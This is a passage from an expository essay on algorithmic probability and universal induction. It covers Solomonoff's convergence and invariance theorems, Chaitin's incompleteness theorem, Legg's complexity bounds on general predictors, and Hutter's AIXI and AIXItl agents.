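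A truly universal machine has infinitely many programs, including one for every computable pattern. It also has programs that print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Suppose that program 110 printed three 0s and then stalled in this way. *M*(000) would still be 13/32, but *M*(0000) and *M*(0001) would add up to only 18/64, less than *M*(000), because the weight of the stalled program goes to neither continuation. Solomonoff always rescaled the two values so that the probabilities added up to 1, which in this example gives a probability of 17/18 that the next symbol is 0. Levin did not rescale them. No algorithm can remove all the stalling programs in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem.

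### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these predictions are good for any source of data that a computer could simulate. Let μ be the true source, a computable rule that gives the probability of each next bit in light of the earlier ones. Let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into sequences with μ's probabilities. At each step, we take the probability of a 1 according to *M*, subtract the true probability according to μ, and square the difference. The expected total of these squared errors, over an infinitely long sequence, satisfies

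total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*(μ)

Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347, the machine's total expected squared error on a source with a 1,000-bit program is at most about 347, however long the sequence. If the source is deterministic, a prediction no better than a coin toss has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the machine can make at most 1,386 such predictions.

The proof depends on a property called dominance. The shortest program for μ is one of the programs that coin tosses can produce, and it comes up with probability 2^−*K*(μ). The tosses after it then produce *x* with probability μ(*x*). So for every *x*,

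*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^−*K*(μ) × μ(*x*)

The logarithm of μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*) therefore never exceeds *K*(μ) ln 2. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each symbol. By a standard inequality, the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that step, so the total expected squared error is at most half of *K*(μ) ln 2. This bound applies to Solomonoff's rescaled version of *M*. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff notes that Péter Gács proved convergence without rescaling, but with a larger constant.

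Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. *M* comes to predict the digits of π with near certainty and gives the random bits probabilities close to 1/2. No method can reliably predict the random bits, and the theorem compares *M* only with the true probabilities.

The bound is much tighter than those of conventional statistics, where the total error usually grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Solomonoff explains the difference in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986). Statistical models usually contain parameters with infinitely many digits, such as the exact bias of a coin, whereas his theorem assumes a source with a finite description.

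However, the theorem limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff considered a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then gets questions about linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a longer program than one that covers algebra alone, so the bound allows a new burst of errors at the switch. A long record of good predictions therefore does not guarantee that the next one will be good. The theorem also assumes that the predictions do not influence the data. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI uses a similar prior when a machine's actions affect the data it receives.

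A more basic objection is that nature may not be computable. Another guarantee holds even then, because it compares *M* with other predictors instead of with the truth. Suppose that a predictor loses −log₂ *q* points whenever it gave probability *q* to the symbol that came next, so that it loses 1 point for a probability of 1/2 and about 0.15 for a probability of 0.9. By dominance, the total loss of *M* on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program in bits. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can therefore never get more than 1,000 points ahead of *M*, even on data that no computer could generate. This guarantee is of little use if no computable predictor does well on the data, but in that case no machine we could build would do well either.

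Vitányi considers this a partial solution to the old problem of choosing a prior. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, his introduction to a reprint of the 1964 work, he writes that one universal prior can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though it is incomputable. This prior also depends on the choice of machine.

### How much the choice of machine matters

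There are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own *M*. Suppose that machine *U* can imitate machine *V* once it has read a translation program of *r* bits. Every program for *V* then works on *U* with *r* extra bits at the front, so each of its weights shrinks by a factor of 2^*r*, and

*M* on *U* ≥ 2^−*r* × *M* on *V*

The same argument works in the other direction, with a possibly different translator. The two priors therefore differ by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the data. Solomonoff had this result, now called the invariance theorem, in 1960. It ensures that the convergence theorem holds on every universal machine, although *K*(μ) may be larger on one than on another.

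But a constant factor can be enormous. For a 100-bit translator, it is 2^100, or about 10^30. Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and the program for this hypothesis on some machine is 100 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. On average, the evidence offsets the extra 100 bits after about 1,200 tosses. If two hypotheses have predicted the same data so far, their relative weights depend entirely on the machine.

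The toy machine illustrates this if we swap the codes of two programs, so that 00 now prints three 0s followed by 1s, and 110 prints 0 forever. After the data 000, the probability that the next symbol is 1 rises from 9/26 to 17/26, so the more likely symbol changes from 0 to 1. If the next symbol is 0, the two machines then nearly agree. The original gives another 0 a probability of 33/34, and the altered one gives it 17/18.

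*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it has been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue. The emeralds observed so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. A natural programming language has a shorter program for green than for grue, but a language with "grue" among its basic terms may not. Since Solomonoff's theory does not favor one universal machine over another, it does not explain why anyone should expect the next emerald to be green.

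The usual reply is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. For data from a computable source, predictions based on any two machines converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and so to each other. Sterkenburg accepts this but points out that if we fix a particular sequence and vary the machine, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be "literally anything". There are also exceptional sequences on which the predictions of two universal predictors never converge.

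Solomonoff recommended using the choice of machine, which he did not regard as a defect, to express what a researcher already knows, by giving short codes to concepts that seem likely to be useful. This makes *K*(μ) smaller if the researcher is right. In a 2003 report he said that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each kind of problem. This is sensible advice, but it means giving up on a prior that is independent of human judgment. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter describes formally identifying "natural" universal machines as the field's most important and probably hardest open problem.

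The dependence matters most when data are scarce, as they would be for a machine considering an untried design for its successor. The machine might have plenty of data on earlier designs but none on whether the new one behaves differently in a situation that has never come up. Its prediction would then depend largely on whether the program in which the new design behaves differently is shorter than the one in which it behaves the same.

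### Why no computable predictor can match the universal prior

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for learning from experience. Putnam required such a rule to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved, with an argument based on Gödel's, that no rule can meet both requirements.

Let *P* be any computable predictor. We build a sequence one bit at a time by running *P* on the bits so far and then doing the opposite of what it predicts:

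- If *P* gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, the next bit is 0.
- Otherwise, the next bit is 1.

Because *P* is computable, this sequence is computable too. Yet *P* never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, and the total error grows without limit.

A simple sequence defeats Laplace's rule of succession. Each bit is 0 if the rule gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Before any data the probability of 1 is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. This brings it back to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The resulting sequence, 0101010..., keeps alternating, but the rule's predictions never reflect this pattern because it only counts the symbols and ignores their order.

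*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that *M* is not computable. If *M* were computable, a program of some finite length *k* would generate the sequence in which *M* gives each next bit a probability of at most 1/2. By dominance, *M* would then give every beginning of this sequence a probability of at least 2^−*k*. But each bit at least halves the probability, so after *k* + 1 bits it would be at most 2^−(*k*+1), a contradiction. Such a sequence exists, but no program generates it, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

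Putnam's argument produces a different sequence to defeat each predictor, rather than one that defeats them all. Given *P*, we can write a new predictor that contains *P*'s code, computes the sequence that defeats *P*, and gives it some weight alongside *P*'s own predictions. The new predictor soon learns that sequence, but another sequence defeats it. Similarly, adding a consistency axiom to PA produces a stronger system that still cannot prove its own consistency. A machine could improve its predictor in this way repeatedly without ever reaching *M*. The computer scientist Shane Legg later showed that predictors able to learn more complex sequences must themselves be more complex.

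Solomonoff held that a predictor must be incomputable to have what he called completeness, the ability to discover any describable regularity in the data. He said of incomputability, "It's not a bug, it's a feature", meaning that every computable predictor misses some regularities, whether or not its designers know which ones.

### Approximation from below

No program computes *M*(*x*) exactly, but a program can approximate it from below, meaning its estimate never falls and gets as close to *M*(*x*) as we like if we wait long enough. The program runs every possible input in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn. Whenever it finds a new minimal program *p* for *x*, it adds 2^−|*p*| to the estimate.

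Because of the halting problem, there is no general way to find out whether a program that has not yet printed *x* will ever do so, which makes it hard to know when to stop running it.

Predictions are harder to approximate than *M*(*x*), because each is a ratio of two totals that are both still rising. Suppose the original toy machine's program 110 prints 000 quickly but then takes a week to print its first 1. During that week, the known programs contribute 17/64 to the continuation 0 and 1/64 to the continuation 1, so the estimated probability of 1 is about 6%. When the slow program finally prints its 1, the estimate jumps to 35%. On a universal machine, later discoveries could lower it again. Predictions from *M* are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but without any signal that they have settled.

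Sterkenburg gives a short proof that these predictions cannot be approximated from below. Suppose they could. A program could then print 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, print a single 0, and repeat. It would always reach that confirmation, because the predictor eventually learns to predict any computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

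Solomonoff maintained to the end of his life that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. He recommended searching for short programs that reproduce the data and predicting with the best ones found in the time available. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter program possible, so program length gives a clear measure of the search's progress. He compared *M* to a gold standard, useful for judging practical methods even though nobody can use it directly.

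He also accepted the drawback he had listed in his 1985 essay, that a slightly longer search might always find a better model. We can therefore tell that a practical predictor has improved, because it has found a shorter program, but we cannot tell how far it still is from *M*.

Part of the theory still holds when the method is approximated. A computer can average the predictions of a million computable predictors with equal starting weights, provided that each always produces an answer. By the same dominance argument, the average's total loss will never exceed that of the best predictor by more than log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 points. This guarantee covers only the predictors on the list, so if all of them miss a pattern, the average may miss it too.

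Neth argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's theory cannot be combined. Supporters respond to concerns about the choice of machine by saying that predictions from different machines eventually converge, and to concerns about incomputability by recommending computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge. For each one, there is a sequence that it can never learn but that the other may learn easily. In such cases, the same data can make their predictions differ more.

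Sterkenburg doubts that the instruction to "approximate *M*" gives any guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit such that the predictor counts as an approximation of *M*. The instruction therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone specifies which machine to use and what makes an approximation good after a limited time. The objection also applies to neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction, because their success depends on which patterns they can learn in practice, and the convergence theorem does not determine this.

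In the 1990s, Solomonoff tested the practical value of his ideas by starting a company to predict the stock market. According to Gács and Vitányi, he eventually gave it up because "convergence was not fast enough".

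## 1971 to 2006: incompleteness applied to complexity and prediction

Gregory Chaitin, who worked for IBM in Buenos Aires in the early 1970s, was the first to combine Gödel's theorem with the idea of measuring complexity by program length. He asked which texts a formal system can prove to be complex. We can prove that a text is simple by running a short program that prints it. But proving that a text is complex requires showing that every short program either prints something else or runs forever, which is hard because of the halting problem.

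### Chaitin's theorem

The two-page note *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Chaitin, 1971) measured complexity by the size of a Turing machine. A longer paper, *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974), restated its result in bits. For every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove "*K*(*x*) is greater than *L*" for any particular text *x*. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many texts.

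The proof adapts Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" seems to define a number in twelve words, which contradicts the phrase. Chaitin replaced definitions with programs and proofs. A program can go through all PA proofs in order until it finds a proof of "*K*(*x*) is greater than *n*" for some text *x*, then print *x* and halt. The program has to contain PA's axioms, a proof checker and the number *n*. If everything except *n* takes 5,000 bits and we reserve 13 bits for *n*, enough for any number below 8,192, the program is 5,013 bits long. We set *n* to 5,013.

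If this program ever halts, it prints a text *x*, so *K*(*x*) is at most 5,013. PA can verify the run step by step, so it also proves this bound. But the program halts only when it finds a PA proof that *K*(*x*) is greater than 5,013, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the search never ends, and 5,013 can serve as *L*.

The 5,000 bits are only an illustration. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same round figure for the standard axioms of set theory, while *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that *L* is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of system and machine.

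In 1931 Gödel could write down the sentence that his system failed to prove. For statements about complexity, *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that a program can compute a suitable *L* from a system's axioms, but no program can produce, for every consistent system, a text whose complexity exceeds that *L*. Tossing a coin enough times will almost certainly produce such a text. Of all possible records of 6,000 tosses, fewer than one in 10^296 has a complexity of 5,013 or less.

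In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalls phoning Gödel in early 1974 to describe his new proof. Gödel answered, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." Chaitin agreed, but thought the Berry paradox revealed something about information.

A machine could also use coin tosses to acquire new axioms easily. It could toss a coin *n* times and add the axiom that the record of the tosses has a complexity of at least *n* − 1,000. The chance that this axiom is false is less than 1 in 2^1000, and for large *n* PA cannot prove it. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) shows that such axioms are safe but almost useless. Suppose that, for more than a fraction 1/2^1000 of the possible records, adding the axiom would let PA prove some sentence *A*. PA can prove that the axiom is false for less than that fraction of records, so it must be true for at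 least one of the records that lead to *A*. *A* follows whichever record that is, so PA already proves *A* without any coin tosses.

However, that direct proof may be far longer. Random axioms can drastically shorten some proofs unless NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) equals PSPACE (the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory).

Carefully chosen axioms of the same form are much more powerful. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that all the true statements "*K*(*x*) is greater than *n*" together imply every true sentence of the form "every number has the property *P*", where a computer can check *P* for each number. The consistency of PA can be written as a sentence of this form. But no program can list all of these statements without including false ones, so a machine cannot use them all as axioms.

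### What the bound measures

Chaitin concluded that axioms contain a measurable amount of information, and that a system cannot prove more than its axioms contain. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) quotes his later metaphor that "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield a "twenty-pound theorem".

One of Chaitin's theorems supports this picture for statements about complexity itself. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that eventually halt. An axiom that gives the value of *h* takes about *n* bits, and it is enough to identify every text of complexity up to *n*. Knowing *h*, we can run these programs in parallel until *h* of them have halted, and then we know that the rest never will. Axioms with substantially fewer than *n* bits in total are not enough.

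However, *L* fails as a general measure of a system's strength. In *Algorithmic information theory* (van Lambalgen, 1989), the Dutch logician Michiel van Lambalgen criticized Chaitin's reading. According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many systems of increasing strength between PA and set theory share the same *L*, and that nobody knew whether set theory has a larger *L* than PA.

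Raatikainen measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list of all programs. He shows that reordering the list can make *L* equal 0 for every sound system from a very weak arithmetic up to set theory. Another reordering lets a system prove that the number 1 is far more complex than the system's own axioms. He grants that these orderings are bizarre, but denies that any one ordering is the natural one.

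Other examples do not depend on odd orderings. Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, proves very little. If we add a long enough finite list of true sentences stating that particular programs never halt, its *L* becomes larger than that of second-order arithmetic, which has more than enough axioms for ordinary mathematics. The enlarged system still proves hardly any mathematics. The complexity of the axioms is also a poor measure of strength. A huge, patternless collection of axioms such as 7 = 7 and 912 = 912 is very complex, yet all of them follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

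A program limits *L* if it runs forever but PA cannot prove, for any text, that the program never prints it. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that a self-referential construction similar to the diagonal lemma yields such a program. If it is *k* bits long, PA cannot prove that any text has a complexity above *k*. Raatikainen instead traces *L* to the first program in the list that runs forever without the system being able to prove it, which is not quite right. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and prints 0 if it finds one runs forever, and PA cannot prove this. But PA can prove that the program never prints 1, so the program does not stop PA from proving that 1 is complex. Raatikainen's main point survives this correction, since the length of a program that does limit *L* has no evident connection with how much mathematics PA can prove.

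In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021), Porter tried to vindicate Chaitin's interpretation. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) replies that Porter defends only a much weaker principle. It also proves that Chaitin's principle, that ten pounds of axioms cannot prove a twenty-pound theorem, fails if weight is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A self-improving machine that adopted axioms to raise its *L* might therefore get no better at proving anything useful.

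### Powerful predictors are complex

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, applied Chaitin's method of proof to prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He wanted to know whether a computable predictor could be simple and still approach the generality of Solomonoff's.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits so far, always halts, and outputs a guess for the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last wrong guess. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

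A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will learn a sequence that repeats a random million-bit block forever, although that sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder. We call a predictor *n*-general if it learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. Legg proved that an *n*-general predictor must have a complexity of about *n* or more (Theorem 4.3).

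The proof uses the sequence from Putnam's argument, in which every bit is the opposite of what a predictor *p* guesses. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than *p*. Since *p* guesses every bit wrong, it can be *n*-general only if the sequence has a complexity above *n*. So *p* has a complexity of at least *n* minus that constant.

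Lemma 4.2 shows that this is close to the best possible result, because an *n*-general predictor exists whose complexity is at most about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits plus a constant. For *n* = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The construction resembles Chaitin's axiom about halting programs. Let *h* now be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. Given *k* bits of data, the predictor works as follows:

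1. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits.
2. It finds the programs among these whose first *k* bits match the data.
3. It takes the first such program in alphabetical order and guesses the next bit that program printed.

From some point on, only the *h* programs that print forever reach the required length, because the others have stopped printing. These *h* programs produce finitely many sequences, and enough data will distinguish the right one from the others, so the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes. But the predictor has to contain the correct value of *h*, and no program can compute *h* from *n* for every *n*.

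### Predictive power without proof

Legg's Theorem 7.1 states that for any formal system that can express claims of the form "predictor *p* is *n*-general", there is a bound *m* such that the system cannot prove any such claim when *n* is greater than *m*.

Suppose a program searches all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that a particular predictor *p* is *n*-general, and then prints *p*. The program's length is a constant, which covers the axioms and the proof checker, plus roughly log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*. If the search succeeded, the complexity of *p* would be at most this length. But by Theorem 4.3, an *n*-general predictor has a complexity of about *n* or more, which exceeds the program's length when *n* is large. The search must therefore fail for large *n*.

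Legg states the theorem for every consistent system, but this argument also needs the system to be sound for statements about generality, so that *p* really is *n*-general if the system proves it. A consistent system may still prove a false statement of this kind. One example is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, applied to a predictor that guesses 0 until it finds a contradiction in PA and then switches to a better method. The system proves that the switch will happen, so it also proves that the predictor has whatever generality PA can prove of the better method. In fact, the predictor guesses 0 forever and never learns even the sequence 1111...

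For systems that contain PA, we can repair the proof so that consistency is enough. Such a system can prove Theorem 4.3 and reproduce the search that printed *p*. It would therefore prove that *p* is too simple to be *n*-general, contradicting the proof that the search found. A consistent but unsound system can still prove false statements about generality, but only for values of *n* up to its bound.

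The predictor in Lemma 4.2 shows how a program can be powerful without being provably powerful. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) possible values of *h*, so we could in principle write one version of the program for each value and prove that the list contains an *n*-general predictor. When *n* is above the bound *m*, no proof in the system can identify which version it is. Running all the versions and combining their guesses would not solve the problem, because the combined program would need no information beyond *n* and so, by Theorem 4.3, would be too simple to be *n*-general. An extra axiom giving the value of *h* would identify the right version, but a machine could not check the axiom by running programs, because no finite run can confirm that a program will print forever.

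Legg extends the results to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns which actions earn rewards and so has to predict those rewards. He concludes that it is "impossible to discover extremely powerful reinforcement learning algorithms mathematically". "Discover" is too strong a word, because the theorem only rules out proving how general such an algorithm is. Someone could still write one by luck or good judgment.

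Legg estimates that *m* is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and universal machine, but gives no calculation. The search program is much like Chaitin's, so *m* is probably similar in size to *L*. Like *L*, *m* depends on the programming language, so it is no better as a measure of what a formal system can establish.

Altman (2026), in *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, claims to prove another limit on predictors, one that would also settle whether P equals NP. Instead of learning sequences, Altman's predictors must decide which texts of a fixed length belong to a set that depends on a program's answers. The paper assumes that its list includes every program and that each one halts on every text of its assigned length. No list satisfies both assumptions, because some programs never halt on any text. If we keep only the second assumption,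 a predictor can run the program on all the texts of that length and read off the set, which contradicts the theorem. The paper therefore adds nothing to Legg's results.

### Sequences that nobody could compute

Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that only sequences that are slow to compute force a general predictor to be long. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first *n* bits in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all sufficiently large *n*. Given *n* bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and keeps those that have matched the data and printed at least one more bit. It then predicts the next bit printed by the first of these in a fixed order. Any program ahead of the correct one is ruled out once it predicts a wrong bit, so the mistakes eventually stop.

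The same argument works with 2^(2^*n*) steps, or any other computable limit, although the predictor for each limit is slightly different. Any program that prints a sequence only a complex predictor can learn must therefore exceed each of these limits again and again. Even the original limit is very high. It allows 2^100 steps for the first 100 bits, which would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps per second.

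The limits in Theorems 4.3 and 7.1 thus come from sequences that are infeasible to compute. If a self-improving machine's data come from a deterministic process that a computer could simulate within 2^*n* steps, the short predictor will learn them, and Lemma 6.2 proves this in advance. The machine could have a proof covering every sequence it was likely to encounter, without a proof that its predictor is 1,000-general. Such a machine would also not need a complex predictor, so Legg's complexity bound would limit its self-improvement much less.

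This guarantee has little practical value, though. After 100 bits of data, the predictor needs up to about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next guess, and it may make a great many mistakes before it finds the right program. Legg's definition of learning also requires perfect guesses from some point on, which no predictor can achieve if the data contain random noise. A machine choosing between two real predictors would need to compare how quickly each one learns, how much computing it needs and how well it handles noise. Legg recognized that a realistic theory would have to limit the resources of both the predictor and the process that generates the data, and expected this to be much harder to analyze.

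Legg inferred from the theorems that work on very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour". One of his reasons is that powerful predictors are too complex to analyze. But complexity alone does not make a program hard to understand. For example, a predictor becomes far more complex if we add a table of a million random bits that it uses only when the data begin with those bits, yet most proofs about it stay almost unchanged.

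His other reason is that Theorem 7.1 rules out proofs of only one kind of claim, that a predictor learns every sequence up to some high complexity. A machine can still prove that a new predictor makes the same guesses as the old one in less time, or that its total loss will never exceed the old one's by more than a fixed amount. These proofs are more useful than a proof of *n*-generality when the machine is considering a single change to its own code.

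Experiments cannot provide the missing proof either. An *n*-general predictor may make any finite number of mistakes before it succeeds, so no finite series of tests can confirm or refute that a predictor is *n*-general. Tests measure how well a predictor performs on particular data within a particular time.

Chaitin had drawn a similar lesson for mathematics in 1974, suggesting that number theorists might adopt well-supported conjectures as new axioms, much as physicists adopt laws. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians often assumed it in their work. The case for experiment is stronger for predictors, because their performance depends on which patterns occur in the world, and mathematics alone cannot determine that.

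## 2000 to 2015: AIXI, from ideal prediction to ideal action

Solomonoff's theory assumes that predictions do not affect the data, but a machine that acts changes the data it receives and has to compare the outcomes of different actions. Marcus Hutter extended the theory to such machines in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Decision theory already described how to act when we know the probability of every outcome. An agent in an unfamiliar world does not have these probabilities, so Hutter replaced them with a version of the universal prior. He argued that the resulting agent, now called AIXI, was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

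### The agent and its equation

In each numbered cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. For a chess-playing agent, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle *m*.

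Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats both sides as programs, each reading what the other writes. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the first action of the policy *p* that maximizes

Σ 2^−|*q*| × (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ)

- The sum is over programs *q* for the environment. It includes every program that, given the agent's past actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards received so far. A single wrong output removes a program permanently.
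- 2^−|*q*| is the program's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior.
- *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ is the total reward from the current cycle to the last if policy *p* acts in environment *q*.

AIXI maximizes over all policies, including those that react to future observations, so it plans ahead. After each action, it receives the environment's response and repeats the calculation. A random environment corresponds to many programs, each containing a different sequence of coin-toss results.

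Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its history, one for environment A and one for environment B. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The right button gives 0 in A and 1 in B. B's program is one bit longer, so A has a probability of 2/3 and B has 1/3. Pressing the right button once reveals which environment is real, after which the agent can choose the better button every time.

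| Cycles left | Expected reward, always left | Expected reward, right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

AIXI therefore tries the right button if at least three cycles remain. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the formula already includes the value of what it would learn. But if B's program is *d* bits longer than A's, AIXI tries the right button only when more than 2^*d* cycles remain. For *d* = 10, this is 1,024 cycles. With fewer cycles left, AIXI presses the left button until the end and never finds out which environment it is in, because the left button gives the same reward in both.

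A predictor does not have this problem, since it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. Hutter found other ways in which acting is harder than predicting. In one of his examples, the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and it has no information about which action leads to which reward. Whatever it chooses, there is an environment in which it receives 0 forever. He also mentions a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, which leaves it no time to learn to recharge.

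Even when mistakes are reversible, an agent can make far more of them than a predictor. An agent that has to guess a secret 20-bit code may need about a million attempts. In prediction, adding 20 bits to the source's program raises Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by only about 7, which allows about 28 more predictions no better than a coin toss. Hutter concluded that no useful bound on an agent's mistakes could depend on the environment's complexity alone.

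Hutter did prove weaker results. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, though not necessarily of those it avoids. For some smaller classes of environments, a single policy eventually earns as much reward on average, in every environment in the class, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter showed that an agent built like AIXI, but with a prior over only such a class, does too.

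### Measuring intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(*p*) = sum of 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(*p*, μ) over all computable environments μ

where *V*(*p*, μ) is the expected total reward of policy *p* in environment μ. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no single environment can dominate by paying huge rewards.

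The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit regularities in many environments. But it scores poorly where the reward depends on alternating between two actions, because it ignores its previous action. A version with a longer memory can learn to alternate, so it scores higher still.

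Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments, but they do not have to favor simplicity.

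AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score by construction, since it maximizes expected reward under essentially the same weights that the score uses. The score is incomputable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation for use as a practical test.

### AIXItl: a vote among programs with proofs

AIXI itself is incomputable, so Hutter designed a computable substitute called AIXItl, in which *t* limits a program's running time per cycle and *l* limits its length. The basic idea is to run every program within these limits and follow the best one. To make comparison possible, each program outputs an estimate of its future reward along with its action. A bad program could win simply by always giving a high estimate, which is why AIXItl requires proofs. It works as follows:

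1. It generates all texts of a chosen length *n* and checks which of them are proofs, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. This means that the program's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs cover, apart from any longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. A program that takes too long gets an estimate of 0.
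4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The true expected reward is incomputable, but a program can approximate it from below, as with *M*(*x*). If a program searches for a limited time and reports only the reward it has confirmed so far, its estimate provably never exceeds its true expected reward.

A formal system must be more than consistent for its proofs to be accepted here. A claim that the expected reward is at least 0.8 implies that a long enough search will find environments whose weighted rewards add up to nearly 0.8. But a consistent system can include the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. A program's estimate could then include rewards from an environment that gives them only after finding a contradiction in PA, and AIXItl would accept the program even though it overestimates its expected reward.

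Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimates are always at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a proof of length *n* or less. The result does not guarantee higher actual rewards, because AIXItl can pass over a program that acts brilliantly but can justify only a low estimate. Changing programs between cycles can also do harm, just as a chess player may struggle to continue someone else's attack.

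The design needs too much computation to be useful in practice. The search for proofs takes about *n*² × 2^*n* steps, and each cycle then takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, 2^*l* is about 10^301. The proofs usually have to be much longer than the programs they describe, so the initial search takes even longer. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible for toy problems at best.

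AIXItl's proofs are about the candidate programs, and its own code never changes. It can therefore adopt a better policy but cannot speed up its search for proofs.

### A search for the fastest provable program

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) applied a similar idea to ordinary computing. Leonid Levin had already found a method that runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, and checks their answers, so it works well only when answers are easy to check. Hutter's algorithm instead starts from a slow program that specifies the right answers and looks for proofs that a faster program always gives the same answers.

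It divides its time between three processes. One uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs, looking for a proof that some program *p* agrees with the specification and finishes within a stated time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating these bounds for the current input. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest known bound, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting it each time. For any provably correct program *p* with a provable time bound *t*(*x*), the total time on input *x* is at most

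5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

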